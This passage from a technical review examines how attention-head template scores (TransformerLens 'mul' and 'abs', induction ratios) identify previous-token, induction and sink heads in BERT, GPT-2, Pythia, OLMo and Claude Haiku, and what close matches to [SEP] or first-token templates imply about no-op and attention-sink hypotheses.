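The summary is also the same for the chain and the star, as the tree weight was in the machine-text study. In both shapes all the tokens join at the same threshold, so all ten numbers in the summary match.

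The barcodes in Cherniavskii and colleagues' study also lose direction, because they use the larger of the two weights between each pair of tokens. The directed graph counts keep edge directions but would not change if someone shuffled the token labels, so they can't distinguish a previous-token chain from a next-token one either. Of the study's features, only the template distances encode which way the chain runs or which token is at the centre of the star.

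## Template scores in GPT-style models

The detectors and acceptability classifiers give hundreds of template distances to another program, which looks for a pattern across all of them. Researchers who study GPT-style models, however, mostly score heads to choose which ones to examine. They look for the few, out of several hundred, that attend to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. They usually use simpler scores than the Frobenius distance, and how a score treats the first token can determine which heads they choose.

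### Templates made from the text

TransformerLens, an open-source library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom for studying the internals of GPT-style models, includes a head detector that compares each head's attention matrix with a template and returns one score per head. The code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) has three built-in templates: previous token, duplicate token and induction. The previous-token template is the same stripe below the diagonal as in the BERT studies. The other two depend on which tokens repeat, so the detector builds them for each text.

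For the duplicate-token template, the program compares every pair of tokens and marks the cell in row i, column j if token j comes before token i and is identical to it. For the induction template, it moves all these marks one column to the right. They then fall on the tokens that came after the earlier copies, which is where an induction head attends in order to continue a repeated sequence. For the text "the cat saw the cat", the templates are:

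```
            duplicate token      induction
the         0  0  0  0  0        0  0  0  0  0
cat         0  0  0  0  0        0  0  0  0  0
saw         0  0  0  0  0        0  0  0  0  0
the         1  0  0  0  0        0  1  0  0  0
cat         0  1  0  0  0        0  0  1  0  0
```

At the second "the", an induction head attends to the first "cat", which followed the first "the", so it can predict "cat" again. If a token occurs twice in a row, the induction mark is on the diagonal, because the token that followed the earlier copy is the current token itself. Tokens must match exactly, so "The" and "the" don't count as copies.

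Only two of the five rows have a marked cell, so a perfect induction head could put at most two fifths of its total attention on the marked cells of this text. On a text without repeated tokens, both templates are empty. Scores from these templates therefore depend heavily on how repetitive the text is.

### Two measures, one ranking

The detector's default measure, "mul", is the overlap score. It multiplies the attention matrix by the template cell by cell, adds up the products and divides by the total attention. The alternative, "abs", adds up the absolute differences between the two matrices, divides by the number of tokens and subtracts the result from 1.

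TransformerLens' documentation page *transformer_lens.head_detector module* recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work. With the built-in templates, however, "abs" adds no information about which heads match best. If a row has one marked cell and the head puts weight a on it, the weight falls short of the template by 1 − a there, and the remaining 1 − a lies on cells where the template has zeros. The row's total difference is therefore 2(1 − a), which depends only on a. A row without a mark always adds 1 to the difference.

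The same reasoning works for any template of zeros and ones. Let n be the number of tokens, m the attention on the marked cells and |T| the number of marked cells. The differences add up to |T| − m on the marked cells and n − m on the others, so

$$\text{abs} = 1 - \frac{|T| + n - 2m}{n} = 2\,\text{mul} - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

On a given text, |T|/n is the same for every head, so the two measures rank the heads identically, apart from ties created when the code rounds "abs" to three decimals. This also holds when the scores are averaged over several texts. The Frobenius distance can rank the heads differently because it also depends on how sharp the attention is.

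The documentation gives the range of "abs" as −1 to 1. That range is correct when each row has at most one mark, as in the previous-token template, but not always for the other two templates. For example, the duplicate-token template has ten marks in a text of five identical tokens. A perfect duplicate-token head would have a "mul" of 0.8 and an "abs" of −0.4, and the worst possible head would have an "abs" of −2.

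"abs" is useful for templates with fractions. A researcher who expects a head to give 0.8 of its attention to one token and 0.2 to another can put those numbers in the template, and "abs" will be highest for a head that divides its attention exactly that way. "mul" can't distinguish that head from one with the two weights reversed.

### How to treat the first token

Suppose a GPT-style model reads a start marker followed by "The dog barked loudly". In one head, each token after "The" gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous token and 0.2 to the start marker. "The" comes right after the start marker, so it gives 0.8 to the marker and 0.2 to itself.

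| Attending token | Start | The | dog | barked | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| barked | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| loudly | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The previous-token template marks four cells, each with a weight of 0.8, so m is 3.2 and "mul" is 3.2/5 = 0.64. The formula above gives an "abs" of 1.28 − 0.8 = 0.48. The squared norm of the matrix is 1 + 4 × 0.68 = 3.72, so the Frobenius distance is √(1 − 6.4/7.72) = 0.41.

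The detector can also leave out the first column. "mul" then excludes all attention to the start marker, including the 0.8 from "The" that matched the template. Of the 2.6 that remains, 2.4 falls on marked cells, so the score rises to 0.92.

| Measure | This head | Perfect previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| "mul" | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| "abs" | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| "mul" without the first column | 0.92 | 1 |
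| "abs" without the first column | 0.84 | 1 |
| Frobenius distance (0 is best) | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The same head on the same text has one score that looks mediocre (0.64) and another that looks nearly perfect (0.92). More than half of the gap between 0.64 and 1 comes from the start marker's own row, where the causal mask allows attention only to the start marker itself.

Leaving out the first column is not always better, because many heads give most of their attention to the first token and would then be scored only on the rest. The next table compares the head above with one that gives 99% of its attention to the first token and 1% to the previous token, both on a text of 128 tokens.

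| Head | "mul" | "mul" without the first column | "abs" without the first column | Frobenius distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% previous token, 20% first token | 0.79 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 1% previous token, 99% first token | 0.02 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

Without the first column, "mul" scores the second head above the first. "abs" doesn't, because it still penalizes a head for putting little attention on the marked cells. With the column included, "mul" can underrate a head whose attention is otherwise regular. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, the share Barbero and colleagues found for a typical prompt in Llama 405B, it can't score above 0.2 on a template that leaves that column empty, however regular the rest of its attention is.

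The full score depends on both how often a head attends to tokens other than the first and where it attends when it does. Reporting the first token's share of attention alongside the score computed without the first token's column separates these two factors.

If the input is a list of texts and the template is built in, the code scores each text without passing on the user's settings. It therefore returns ordinary "mul" scores even when the user asked for "abs" or chose to leave out the first column. When "mul" does leave out the first column, it sets that column's weights to zero in the stored matrices instead of in a copy, so scoring those matrices again gives the reduced score even with the option switched off.

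### Repeated random tokens

Many researchers avoid the problem of how repetitive a text is by making their own. They pick tokens at random, repeat the whole sequence once and measure where each head attends during the second copy. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a head can't match a template merely because related words tend to be neighbours, which was a problem in the BERT studies. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens and averages one cell for each token of the second copy except the last:

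$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

For example, the first cell is the attention from the second copy of token 1 to token 2, which followed token 1 in the first copy. This score averages the attention in the marked cells, whereas "mul" divides by all the attention in the text. A perfect induction head therefore scores 1 on this score but only about 0.5 with "mul", because the first copy contains no marked cells.

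In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) scored the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in this way. They made 128 sequences, each with 100 random tokens repeated once, and averaged the scores. They also measured the mean of the diagonal, which is high for heads that attend to the current token. The table numbers the layers from 0 to 11.

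| Type of head | Where it appears | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | Mostly layers 0 and 1, some in 3 and 4 | 0.97, 0.92, 0.90 |
| Duplicate token | Layers 0 and 3 | 0.70, 0.66, 0.13 |
| Previous token | Layers 2 to 6 | 0.99, 0.53, 0.49 |
| Induction | Layers 5 to 10 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.93 |

The strongest previous-token head is in layer 4, and the strongest induction heads begin in layer 5. This order fits the mechanism, since an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

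The number of heads of each type depends on the cut-off, as it did in BERT. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled heads in the top ten for the previous-token and induction patterns, except those that already had another label. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), which also uses repeated random tokens, requires a score above 0.5 for a previous-token head and 0.3 for an induction head. On the GPT-2 scores, the 0.5 cut-off would keep two previous-token heads instead of ten. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the heads by induction score and finds the bend where the curve flattens. It keeps heads before the bend that score above 0.1, and all heads that score above 0.3.

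Some of the labels also differ from those that Kevin Wang and colleagues gave heads in GPT-2 small in 2023. They labeled head 10 of layer 0 a duplicate-token head and heads 8 and 9 of layer 5 induction heads, but none of the three reached the top ten for its type. Four of the ten highest induction scores belong to heads already labeled for other functions, such as copying a name to the output. One of these, head 7 of layer 10, is labeled as a head that suppresses names, although its induction score is 0.37. Yamagiwa and colleagues kept one label per head and acknowledge that this is a simplification.

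A single behaviour can also produce two high scores. Head 5 of layer 0 has a current-token score of 0.64 and a duplicate-token score of 0.70. These can add up to more than 1 if the current-token score covers the whole text and the duplicate-token score covers only the second copy of the text. Both scores would fit a head that attends to every occurrence of the current token, including the token itself. Such a head would keep nearly all its attention on the current token in the first copy of the text, then split it in the second, with about 0.28 on the current token and 0.70 on its earlier occurrence.

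The duplicate-token and induction templates differ by only one column, so it's worth measuring both. *HeadMem* (2026) did so for heads that retrieve relevant material from a long text in response to a question. In Qwen2.5, these heads attended to the matching token itself rather than the one after it, so they were not induction heads.

### Ratios and their cut-offs

A score of 0.2 means something different in a text of ten tokens than in one of a thousand. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, therefore divides a head's attention to the target by a baseline. The test material consists of 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a pair of random tokens, A and B, somewhere in the filler, and ends with A again, so that a model capable of induction should predict B. For each head, Xu measures the attention from the final A to six kinds of target, including the previous token, the first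 token, the current token and the earlier B. The printed formula is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. The denominator is what each of the other positions would receive if they shared the attention evenly. A head joins the class with its highest ratio if that ratio is at least 30. To count as part of the induction circuit, the group of heads that together perform induction, it needs a ratio of at least 50 for the induction target. Previous-token heads need 100.

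The program can't be computing the formula. Attention to the target is at most 1, so with one target in 256 tokens the formula can't give a ratio above 255. But the strongest previous-token heads have ratios of 27,776 in a model the size of GPT-2 small, and 1.1 million and 98 million in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters.

The denominator is probably the attention the head actually gives to other positions. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a table for a small model lists this baseline separately for each head, with values of 0.003 and 0.004. The paper also reports that in early versions of Pythia 1B the baseline was too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, which made some ratios undefined. This would not happen with a fixed baseline of 1/255.

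If the baseline is the average attention over the other 255 positions, a head that gives the target a share p of its attention has a ratio of 255p/(1 − p). The cut-offs then correspond to the following shares.

| Ratio | Share on the target, formula as printed | Share on the target, measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12% | 11% |
| 50 | 20% | 16% |
| 100 | 39% | 28% |
| 27,776 | Impossible | 99.1% |
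| 1.1 million | Impossible | 99.98% |

The cut-offs are much more lenient than they seem. A head needs to put only about a sixth of its attention on the induction target to count as part of the induction circuit, whereas Clark and colleagues required half for their positional heads. When p is close to 1, the ratio exaggerates small differences because its denominator is close to zero. Raising p from 99.1% to 99.98% multiplies the ratio by about 40.

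The definition also doesn't specify whether the baseline includes the first token. If it doesn't, a head that gives 99% of its attention to the first token and nearly all the rest to the previous one would have a very large previous-token ratio, for the same reason that its "mul" score was perfect without the first column. A large ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that a head attends mainly to the previous token.

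*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) uses a different ratio, called lift, which is the attention to a token divided by the head's average attention to tokens at a similar distance. A lift of 1 means no preference. This helps with heads that favour nearby tokens, which would otherwise seem to prefer any match that happened to be close.

### Removing the heads

Xu then tested whether the selected heads mattered by setting their outputs to zero and measuring how often the model still predicted B correctly. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table shows the results for three models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parts.

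| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads | Without previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3 heads) | 4.40% | 0.00% (8 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3 heads) | 2.20% | 0.00% (9 heads) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% (4 heads) | 1.30% | 0.30% (8 heads) |

Removing three or four high-scoring heads almost eliminated the ability in every model. The evidence is clearest for Pythia and OLMo, where removing random heads did no harm. In OLMoE, removing random heads also lowered accuracy by 3.5 of the 4.8 points. The starting accuracies were also very low. OLMo fell from 1.00% to 0.05%, or from 20 correct answers out of 2,000 to one.

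The previous-token result fits the idea that induction depends on previous-token heads, but it seems to lack a proper control. The paper reports the same three control accuracies for both tests, to the hundredth of a point. The previous-token heads are more numerous than the induction heads and often in different layers, so those accuracies probably come from the random removal used as a control for the induction heads.

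Random controls can also vary widely. When Xu repeated the control for a larger set of eleven heads in Pythia 1B, accuracy after random removal ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. Xu could not find out why the most extreme draw raised accuracy about ninefold. A single random draw is therefore weak evidence in this model, even when its result looks unremarkable.

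The choice of cut-off mattered less in OLMo, where two heads with ratios above 100 accounted for nearly the whole effect. In Pythia 1B, the three heads above 50 accounted for 94% of the effect, the six above 30 for 99%, and the eleven above 10 for all of it. The cut-off of 50 came from an earlier test on Pythia 410M, where removing all eleven heads above it reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero.

Xu checked every head against the induction cut-off, because giving each head only its best-matching label would have hidden many that pass it. In Pythia 1B, 54% of heads had their highest ratio for the first token, as did 78% in OLMo. One head in Pythia 410M had a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, so its label was "first token", but removing that head alone halved the model's induction accuracy.

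Heads that match the same template can have very different effects on a harder task in different models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu gave the same three models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Removing the previous-token heads, which met the same cut-off in all three models, reduced Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points, from 90.4%, but raised OLMo's by 6 points and OLMoE's by 26. A high score shows what a head attends to, but researchers have to test each model to find out whether it needs that head for a given task.

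A low score can also be misleading. Xu followed the three models through training and found that, of the heads in either the early or the final induction circuits, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads turned into attention sinks and were no longer needed for induction. Others became duplicate-token heads and dropped below the induction cut-off, but removing them still damaged induction. Finding the earlier copy of a token is one step in induction, so searching only for the induction pattern misses heads that help with it.

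### Ordinary text and heads with several behaviours

Random sequences help isolate a pattern, but models mostly process ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for examining heads on such text and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5. Its induction score is the average attention on the cells an induction template would mark, computed on a standard dataset instead of repeated random tokens. When a token has several earlier copies, the marked cells share one row's attention, so even an ideal induction head can average well below 1.

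The template score works well for early-layer heads that copy literally, but it misses the looser matches made by many induction heads in the middle layers. One of these heads, at the word "gleam" in a poem, attends to the line break after "dream". The poem has no earlier "gleam", so the induction template has no mark in that row. Luger and colleagues broke down the attention score and found that the head was matching the vowel sound at the end of the line. It then copied the line break, as any other induction head would copy what it found.

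Other heads matched words with their translations, opposites or related family terms, such as "aunt" with "uncle". The poetry head also does some literal induction, so its score could be above zero but would still understate how often it uses the same mechanism. Random tokens would help even less, since they contain rhymes or translations only by chance.

A template of single tokens also ignores the length of a match. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that a token after a two-token match received more than twice the attention of one after a single-token match, and one after a three-token match received even more. The induction template gives all three the same score. The study removed no heads, so it describes what they attend to but not how they affect the model's output.

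Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows why a single label can be wrong even when the evidence for it is good. Earlier research identified it as part of a mechanism for measuring the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that, on a broad range of text, the head had three unrelated behaviours. The last column of the table gives the template that each behaviour would partly match.

| Behaviour | Example | Template |
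|---|---|---|
| Split years | In 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", from "776" to "1" | Previous token |
| Split words | From "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" | Previous token |
| Line breaks | From a line break to an earlier one | Duplicate token |

The three behaviours accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined. The behaviours also formed separate clusters when the team compared the head's queries, keys and outputs, which suggests that the head processes them as different cases. The team is fairly confident that the behaviours are distinct, but has not yet split the head into three simpler heads that together reproduce it.

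The scores for this head would depend mostly on the text. In a document with many long technical words, it could look like a moderate previous-token head. In a poem with short lines, more of its attention would match the duplicate-token template. On random tokens it might match neither template, because the second half of a word would rarely follow the first. If 10% of the tokens in a text were second halves of words, and the head always attended from these to the first halves, this would add 0.1 to its "mul" score for the previous token. A head that gave 10% of its attention to the previous token at every position would get about the same score.

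A correct description of one behaviour can still be incomplete. When the researchers changed the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly from the second part to the first only for years from 1000 to 1986. The earlier examples had not suggested this limit.

A label such as "previous-token head" is therefore safest as a description of what a head does on a particular kind of text. Keeping a separate score for each template avoids having to choose between templates, but the line-width head's two previous-token behaviours would still share one score. An average over the whole text also would not show that these behaviours occur only inside split words and years. Finding that pattern requires looking at the rows where the head matches and checking what those tokens have in common.

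Templates based on positions or identical tokens cannot describe some heads, because a head's attention can depend on information that earlier heads have added. In one text about a trip to Zambia, a middle-layer head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had added information about Zambia at the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to connect a place with something that doesn't belong with it.

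Scores are still a good way to decide where to start. Computing them requires only the attention matrices, which a model produces whenever it processes a text, whereas removing heads requires a new run for every combination. In Pythia 410M, 11 of the 384 heads passed the induction cut-off, and removing those 11 was enough to eliminate the ability in the test. Luger and colleagues also start from scores, using a tool that plots every head by measures such as the induction score. They begin with heads at the extremes, which often do something that people can understand, then read examples from ordinary text and work out which features of the tokens produced the attention. They found a head that matches rhymes this way, starting from a literal induction score.

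## What a close match to the CLS or SEP template means

Many heads in BERT's middle layers attend mostly to [SEP] and so come close to the [SEP] template. Researchers have explained this in two ways. One is that [SEP] holds a summary of the segment or sentence, which the heads collect. The other is the no-op hypothesis, named after the computer instruction that does nothing. Under this hypothesis, a head with nothing useful to add for some token must still put its attention weight somewhere, and [SEP] is a harmless place for it. The attention matrix has the same dark column in either case, so the template distance is the same.

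### Gathering takes two steps

BERT's training favors collecting information at [CLS], because one of the two pre-training tasks is to judge whether the second half of the input follows on from the first, and BERT makes that judgment from the final vector at [CLS]. Clark and colleagues found that [CLS] attends broadly in the last layer, where the entropy of its weights is 3.89 nats, the same as for even attention over 49 tokens. [SEP] could plausibly collect information about a single segment, since it marks where each one ends.

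For other tokens to use information gathered by a marker, the marker has to attend to the words in one layer, and the words have to attend to the marker in a later one. The [CLS] and [SEP] templates mainly measure the later step, which produces the dark column. The earlier step appears only in the marker's own row, one of perhaps 128. If a head gives all its attention to [CLS] in every row except [CLS]'s own, and spreads its attention evenly over the text in that row, its distance to the [CLS] template is 0.06 instead of 0.

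Clark and colleagues therefore checked where [SEP] itself attends. If [SEP] summarised its segment, it should attend to words throughout the segment, but more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP]. This is strong evidence that [SEP] is not a summary, although the small remainder could still carry some information when added up over many heads.

### When heads attend to [SEP], and how much it matters

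The no-op hypothesis also predicts that a head will attend to [SEP] when its usual pattern doesn't apply. In head 10 of layer 8, which links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP], as predicted.

Clark and colleagues then measured how much BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onward, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, these gradients are very small for [SEP]. The chain rule shows what can make them small. If L is the loss, $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for token i, and $v_j$ the value vector of token j, then

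$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

The product is small if the value vector is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. The gradient also treats each weight separately, as if attention to [SEP] could change while all the other weights stayed the same. A small gradient therefore does not show that the head could move its attention from [SEP] to ordinary words without raising the loss.

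### Multiplying weights by vector lengths

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested the value vectors directly. They wrote a head's output for token i as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They then measured each token's contribution as the length of $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of using the weight alone.

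Suppose a head processes "I love you" and gives 0.9 of each token's attention to [SEP] and 0.025 to each of the other four tokens. The transformed vector for [SEP] has length 0.1, and the others each have length 4.

| Attended token | Weight | Vector length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.025 | 4 | 0.10 |
| I | 0.025 | 4 | 0.10 |
| love | 0.025 | 4 | 0.10 |
| you | 0.025 | 4 | 0.10 |
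| [SEP] | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

[SEP] has 90% of the weight but only 18% of the summed contributions, less than any other token. The head's distance to the [SEP] template is 0.08, which is close to a perfect match. If the [SEP] vector also had a length of 4, its contribution would be 3.6 and would dominate the output, but the distance would still be 0.08.

Real BERT heads resemble the version with the short vector. Kobayashi and colleagues used 992 of the Wikipedia segments from the 2019 study and found that [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops generally contributed little despite their large attention weights. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was higher. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for commas and full stops, so the evidence for a no-op is weaker for those tokens. For all other tokens,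 the correlation was −0.06.

This may partly reflect BERT's broader tendency to give common tokens short vectors. Averaged over all heads, vectors tended to be longer for rarer words (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. [SEP] is the 28th most common token in BERT's training data and [CLS] is the 50th.

A contribution to one head's output is also not the same as an effect on the model. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to the feed-forward block, the second part of each layer. This block cannot mix tokens, but it can strengthen or weaken what a position has already received from each of them. The block noticeably changed the ranking of contributions in BERT and GPT-2, especially in certain layers.

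### Ten heads out of 144

Perez and Reinauer suggested that attention to [SEP] is more than a no-op. They fine-tuned BERT to judge acceptability and turned each head's attention graph into two small images, which record the thresholds at which tokens join into connected pieces and at which loops form. They then trained a separate image classifier on the resulting 288 images.

They rated the heads with gradients too, but used gradients of the image classifier's output. For each head, they averaged the size of the gradient over all the pixels in its two images, and then over many sentences. A high rating means small changes to the head's images would strongly affect the classifier's output. They then trained new classifiers on only the highest-rated heads, or on all the others. The table gives the percentage of sentences classified correctly.

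| Number of best heads | Keeping only these | Dropping only these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 80.7 |
| 10 | 81.0 | 80.9 |
| 30 | 82.4 | 80.4 |

Accuracy was 81.2% with all 144 heads, compared with about 69% for accepting every sentence. Repeated runs varied by about 0.3 points, so cutting the number of heads to ten did not measurably lower accuracy. Dropping the ten best heads hardly lowered it either, which means that the other 134 carry much the same information.

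Perez and Reinauer plotted the attention of the three best heads on 20 sentences, and nearly all the maps had a dark [SEP] column. They concluded that attention to [SEP] contains useful information. That is true for their image classifier, but the pruning only removed inputs to that classifier. BERT itself still ran with all 144 heads.

The result is compatible with the no-op hypothesis. If a head attends to [SEP] except where its function applies, its attention weights show where that is. An outside classifier can read this from the weights even if the [SEP] vector is close to zero. The rest of BERT receives only the weighted sum of vectors, so it gets little of this information from the [SEP] term.

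The classifier's gradients fit this account. In acceptable sentences, almost every feature in the images pushed the classifier towards "acceptable", except tokens that joined the others through a weight of about 0.2 to 0.3, which pushed it the other way. In a head dominated by [SEP], these tokens give much of their attention to tokens other than [SEP]. To contradict the no-op hypothesis, Perez and Reinauer would have had to set the [SEP] vectors in these heads to zero and show that BERT's own judgments got worse.

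### Why the first token becomes a sink

The same disagreement has continued about GPT-style models, where the first token is usually the attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one view that the sink is a null position and another that it is a staging area where the model stores information for later use.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives a structural reason why the first token is suitable. Under a causal mask, every later token can attend to the first token, but it can't attend to any of them, so its vector contains no information from the rest of the text. If the first token is always the same beginning-of-sequence marker, its value vector in a given head is the same for every text, so a head that attends to it cannot be collecting a summary of the text.

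This argument applies only to the first position. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. In a strictly causal model, only a later sink, such as an image patch, could hold information about the current input.

Barbero and colleagues argue that the sink keeps the model from mixing its tokens too much. Each layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar for the model to distinguish. Attention to a token with a short value vector leaves the other vectors nearly unchanged, which slows the blending. When the team changed one word in a prompt for Google's Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if the prompt had no beginning-of-sequence marker.

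If this is right, sinks should be stronger in models that are larger or trained on longer texts. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained on passages of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer passages had many. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave more than 0.8 of their attention to the first token, compared with 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. Any such head has a distance of less than 0.45 to a template that marks the first column, so in the largest model a close match to that template does little to distinguish one head from another.

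A sink head can still have a specific function. One head in Gemma's first layer attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence marker. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plotted, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. In text without apostrophes, this head would look like a pure first-token head.

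### What happens when a sink disappears

Removing the first token can make a model much worse at prediction. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always first. When they left it out at test time, the sink disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, the model went from being about as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens to a choice among 1,900. A model trained without a fixed marker formed a sink at whatever token came first, and adding a marker made almost no difference to its loss.

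Removing the marker can be harmful even if the no-op hypothesis is right, because the attention it received shifts to the other tokens. In the "I love you" example, deleting [SEP] while keeping the other scores the same raises each remaining weight from 0.025 to 0.25. Each of the other four contributions grows from 0.1 to 1, so a head that added very little now adds a large vector at every position. Setting the marker's value vector to zero is a better test because it leaves the weights unchanged.

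In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) made both changes in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them as tokens. They first sorted the sinks by two measurements. In one group, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length, as the no-op hypothesis predicts. In the other, which they call broadcast sinks, the value vector had an ordinary length, and the head added nearly the same vector at every position. Both groups occurred in the same model, with the no-op sinks mostly in early and middle layers and the broadcast sinks in deeper ones. The table shows how much each change affected the model's final vectors.

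| Change | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Little | A lot |
| Remove attention to the sink | A lot | A lot |
| Insert an ordinary token's value vector | A lot | A lot |
| Insert the head's average sink vector | Little | Much less than an ordinary vector |

The last row complicates the gathering explanation. If a broadcast sink carried a summary of the image, replacing its vector with an average one should have done as much damage as replacing it with an ordinary one. In the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested, the sink seems to supply largely the same vector for every image, so it acts more like a constant that the head adds in varying amounts than like a no-op or a summary.

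Sinks also become less necessary when a model has another way to do nothing. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, altered BERT's softmax so that, with their best setting, any attention weight below about 0.029 became exactly zero. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would then output nothing. After this change, BERT predicted hidden words slightly better, and its largest internal values fell from about 735 to 20. In the original model, extreme values occurred almost entirely at [SEP], commas and full stops. *Quantizable Transformers* attributes them to heads pushing their scores ever further apart to come close to doing nothing.

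*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate that can shrink a head's output directly. Models trained with the gate on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink and performed better than those without it. So language models don't inherently need sinks, although a model that learned to rely on one may need it.

The gate had a different effect in the vision models that Fesser and colleagues trained. No-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate can replace a no-op, but it doesn't supply the shared vector that a broadcast sink adds.

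Results from causal models may not carry over to BERT, where attention runs both ways. Diffusion language models are closer to BERT in this respect. They fill in masked text over several rounds, and their sinks move between rounds. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the strongest sinks in such models causes only small losses. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the moving sink always has the shortest vector, as sinks in GPT-style models do.

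### Attention to the sink does not identify inactive heads

If attending to the first token always meant doing nothing, the heads with the most attention there would be the safest to remove. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores for finding inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they zeroed the output of the selected heads and recorded how many they could remove while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within one percentage point of the original.

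Average attention to the first token, which is the overlap score for a first-column template, allowed 4.6% of heads to be removed on average. The best of the other 11 scores for each model allowed 12.2%. That second figure is inflated because the best score was chosen after the results were known, but one score, the average length of a head's output relative to the rest of its layer, came first in eight of the 14 models. In an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, that score allowed 19.5% of heads to be removed, compared with 1.5% for attention to the first token.

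First-token attention did best in three models, but in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B it identified only 8.6% of heads as removable. Barbero and colleagues count 46% of that model's heads as strong sinks. The two studies used different texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many sink heads still do something important for a few tokens. Removing such a head for the whole text also removes its output at those tokens. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, conversely, a model can depend on the beginning-of-sequence marker but do without some of the heads that attend to it.

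### Measurements to report beside the distance

A head with a small distance to the [CLS], [SEP] or first-token template could be doing at least three things: performing a no-op, adding a constant vector or passing on a summary of the text. If the head's attention is strongly concentrated in one column, a few more measurements would distinguish between them.

| Measurement | No-op | Constant vector | Summary |
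|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the marker's transformed value vector | Close to zero | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Marker attends broadly in an earlier layer | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Effect of setting the vector to zero | Small | Large | Large |
| Effect of inserting the marker's vector from another text | Small | Small | Large |

The vector length is the cheapest to add, because the model computes the value vectors in the same run as the attention weights. It is also a reliable sign when the match is very close. Fesser and colleagues prove that if a head gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to a sink, its output is no longer than δ and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's vector can be no longer than

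$$\frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

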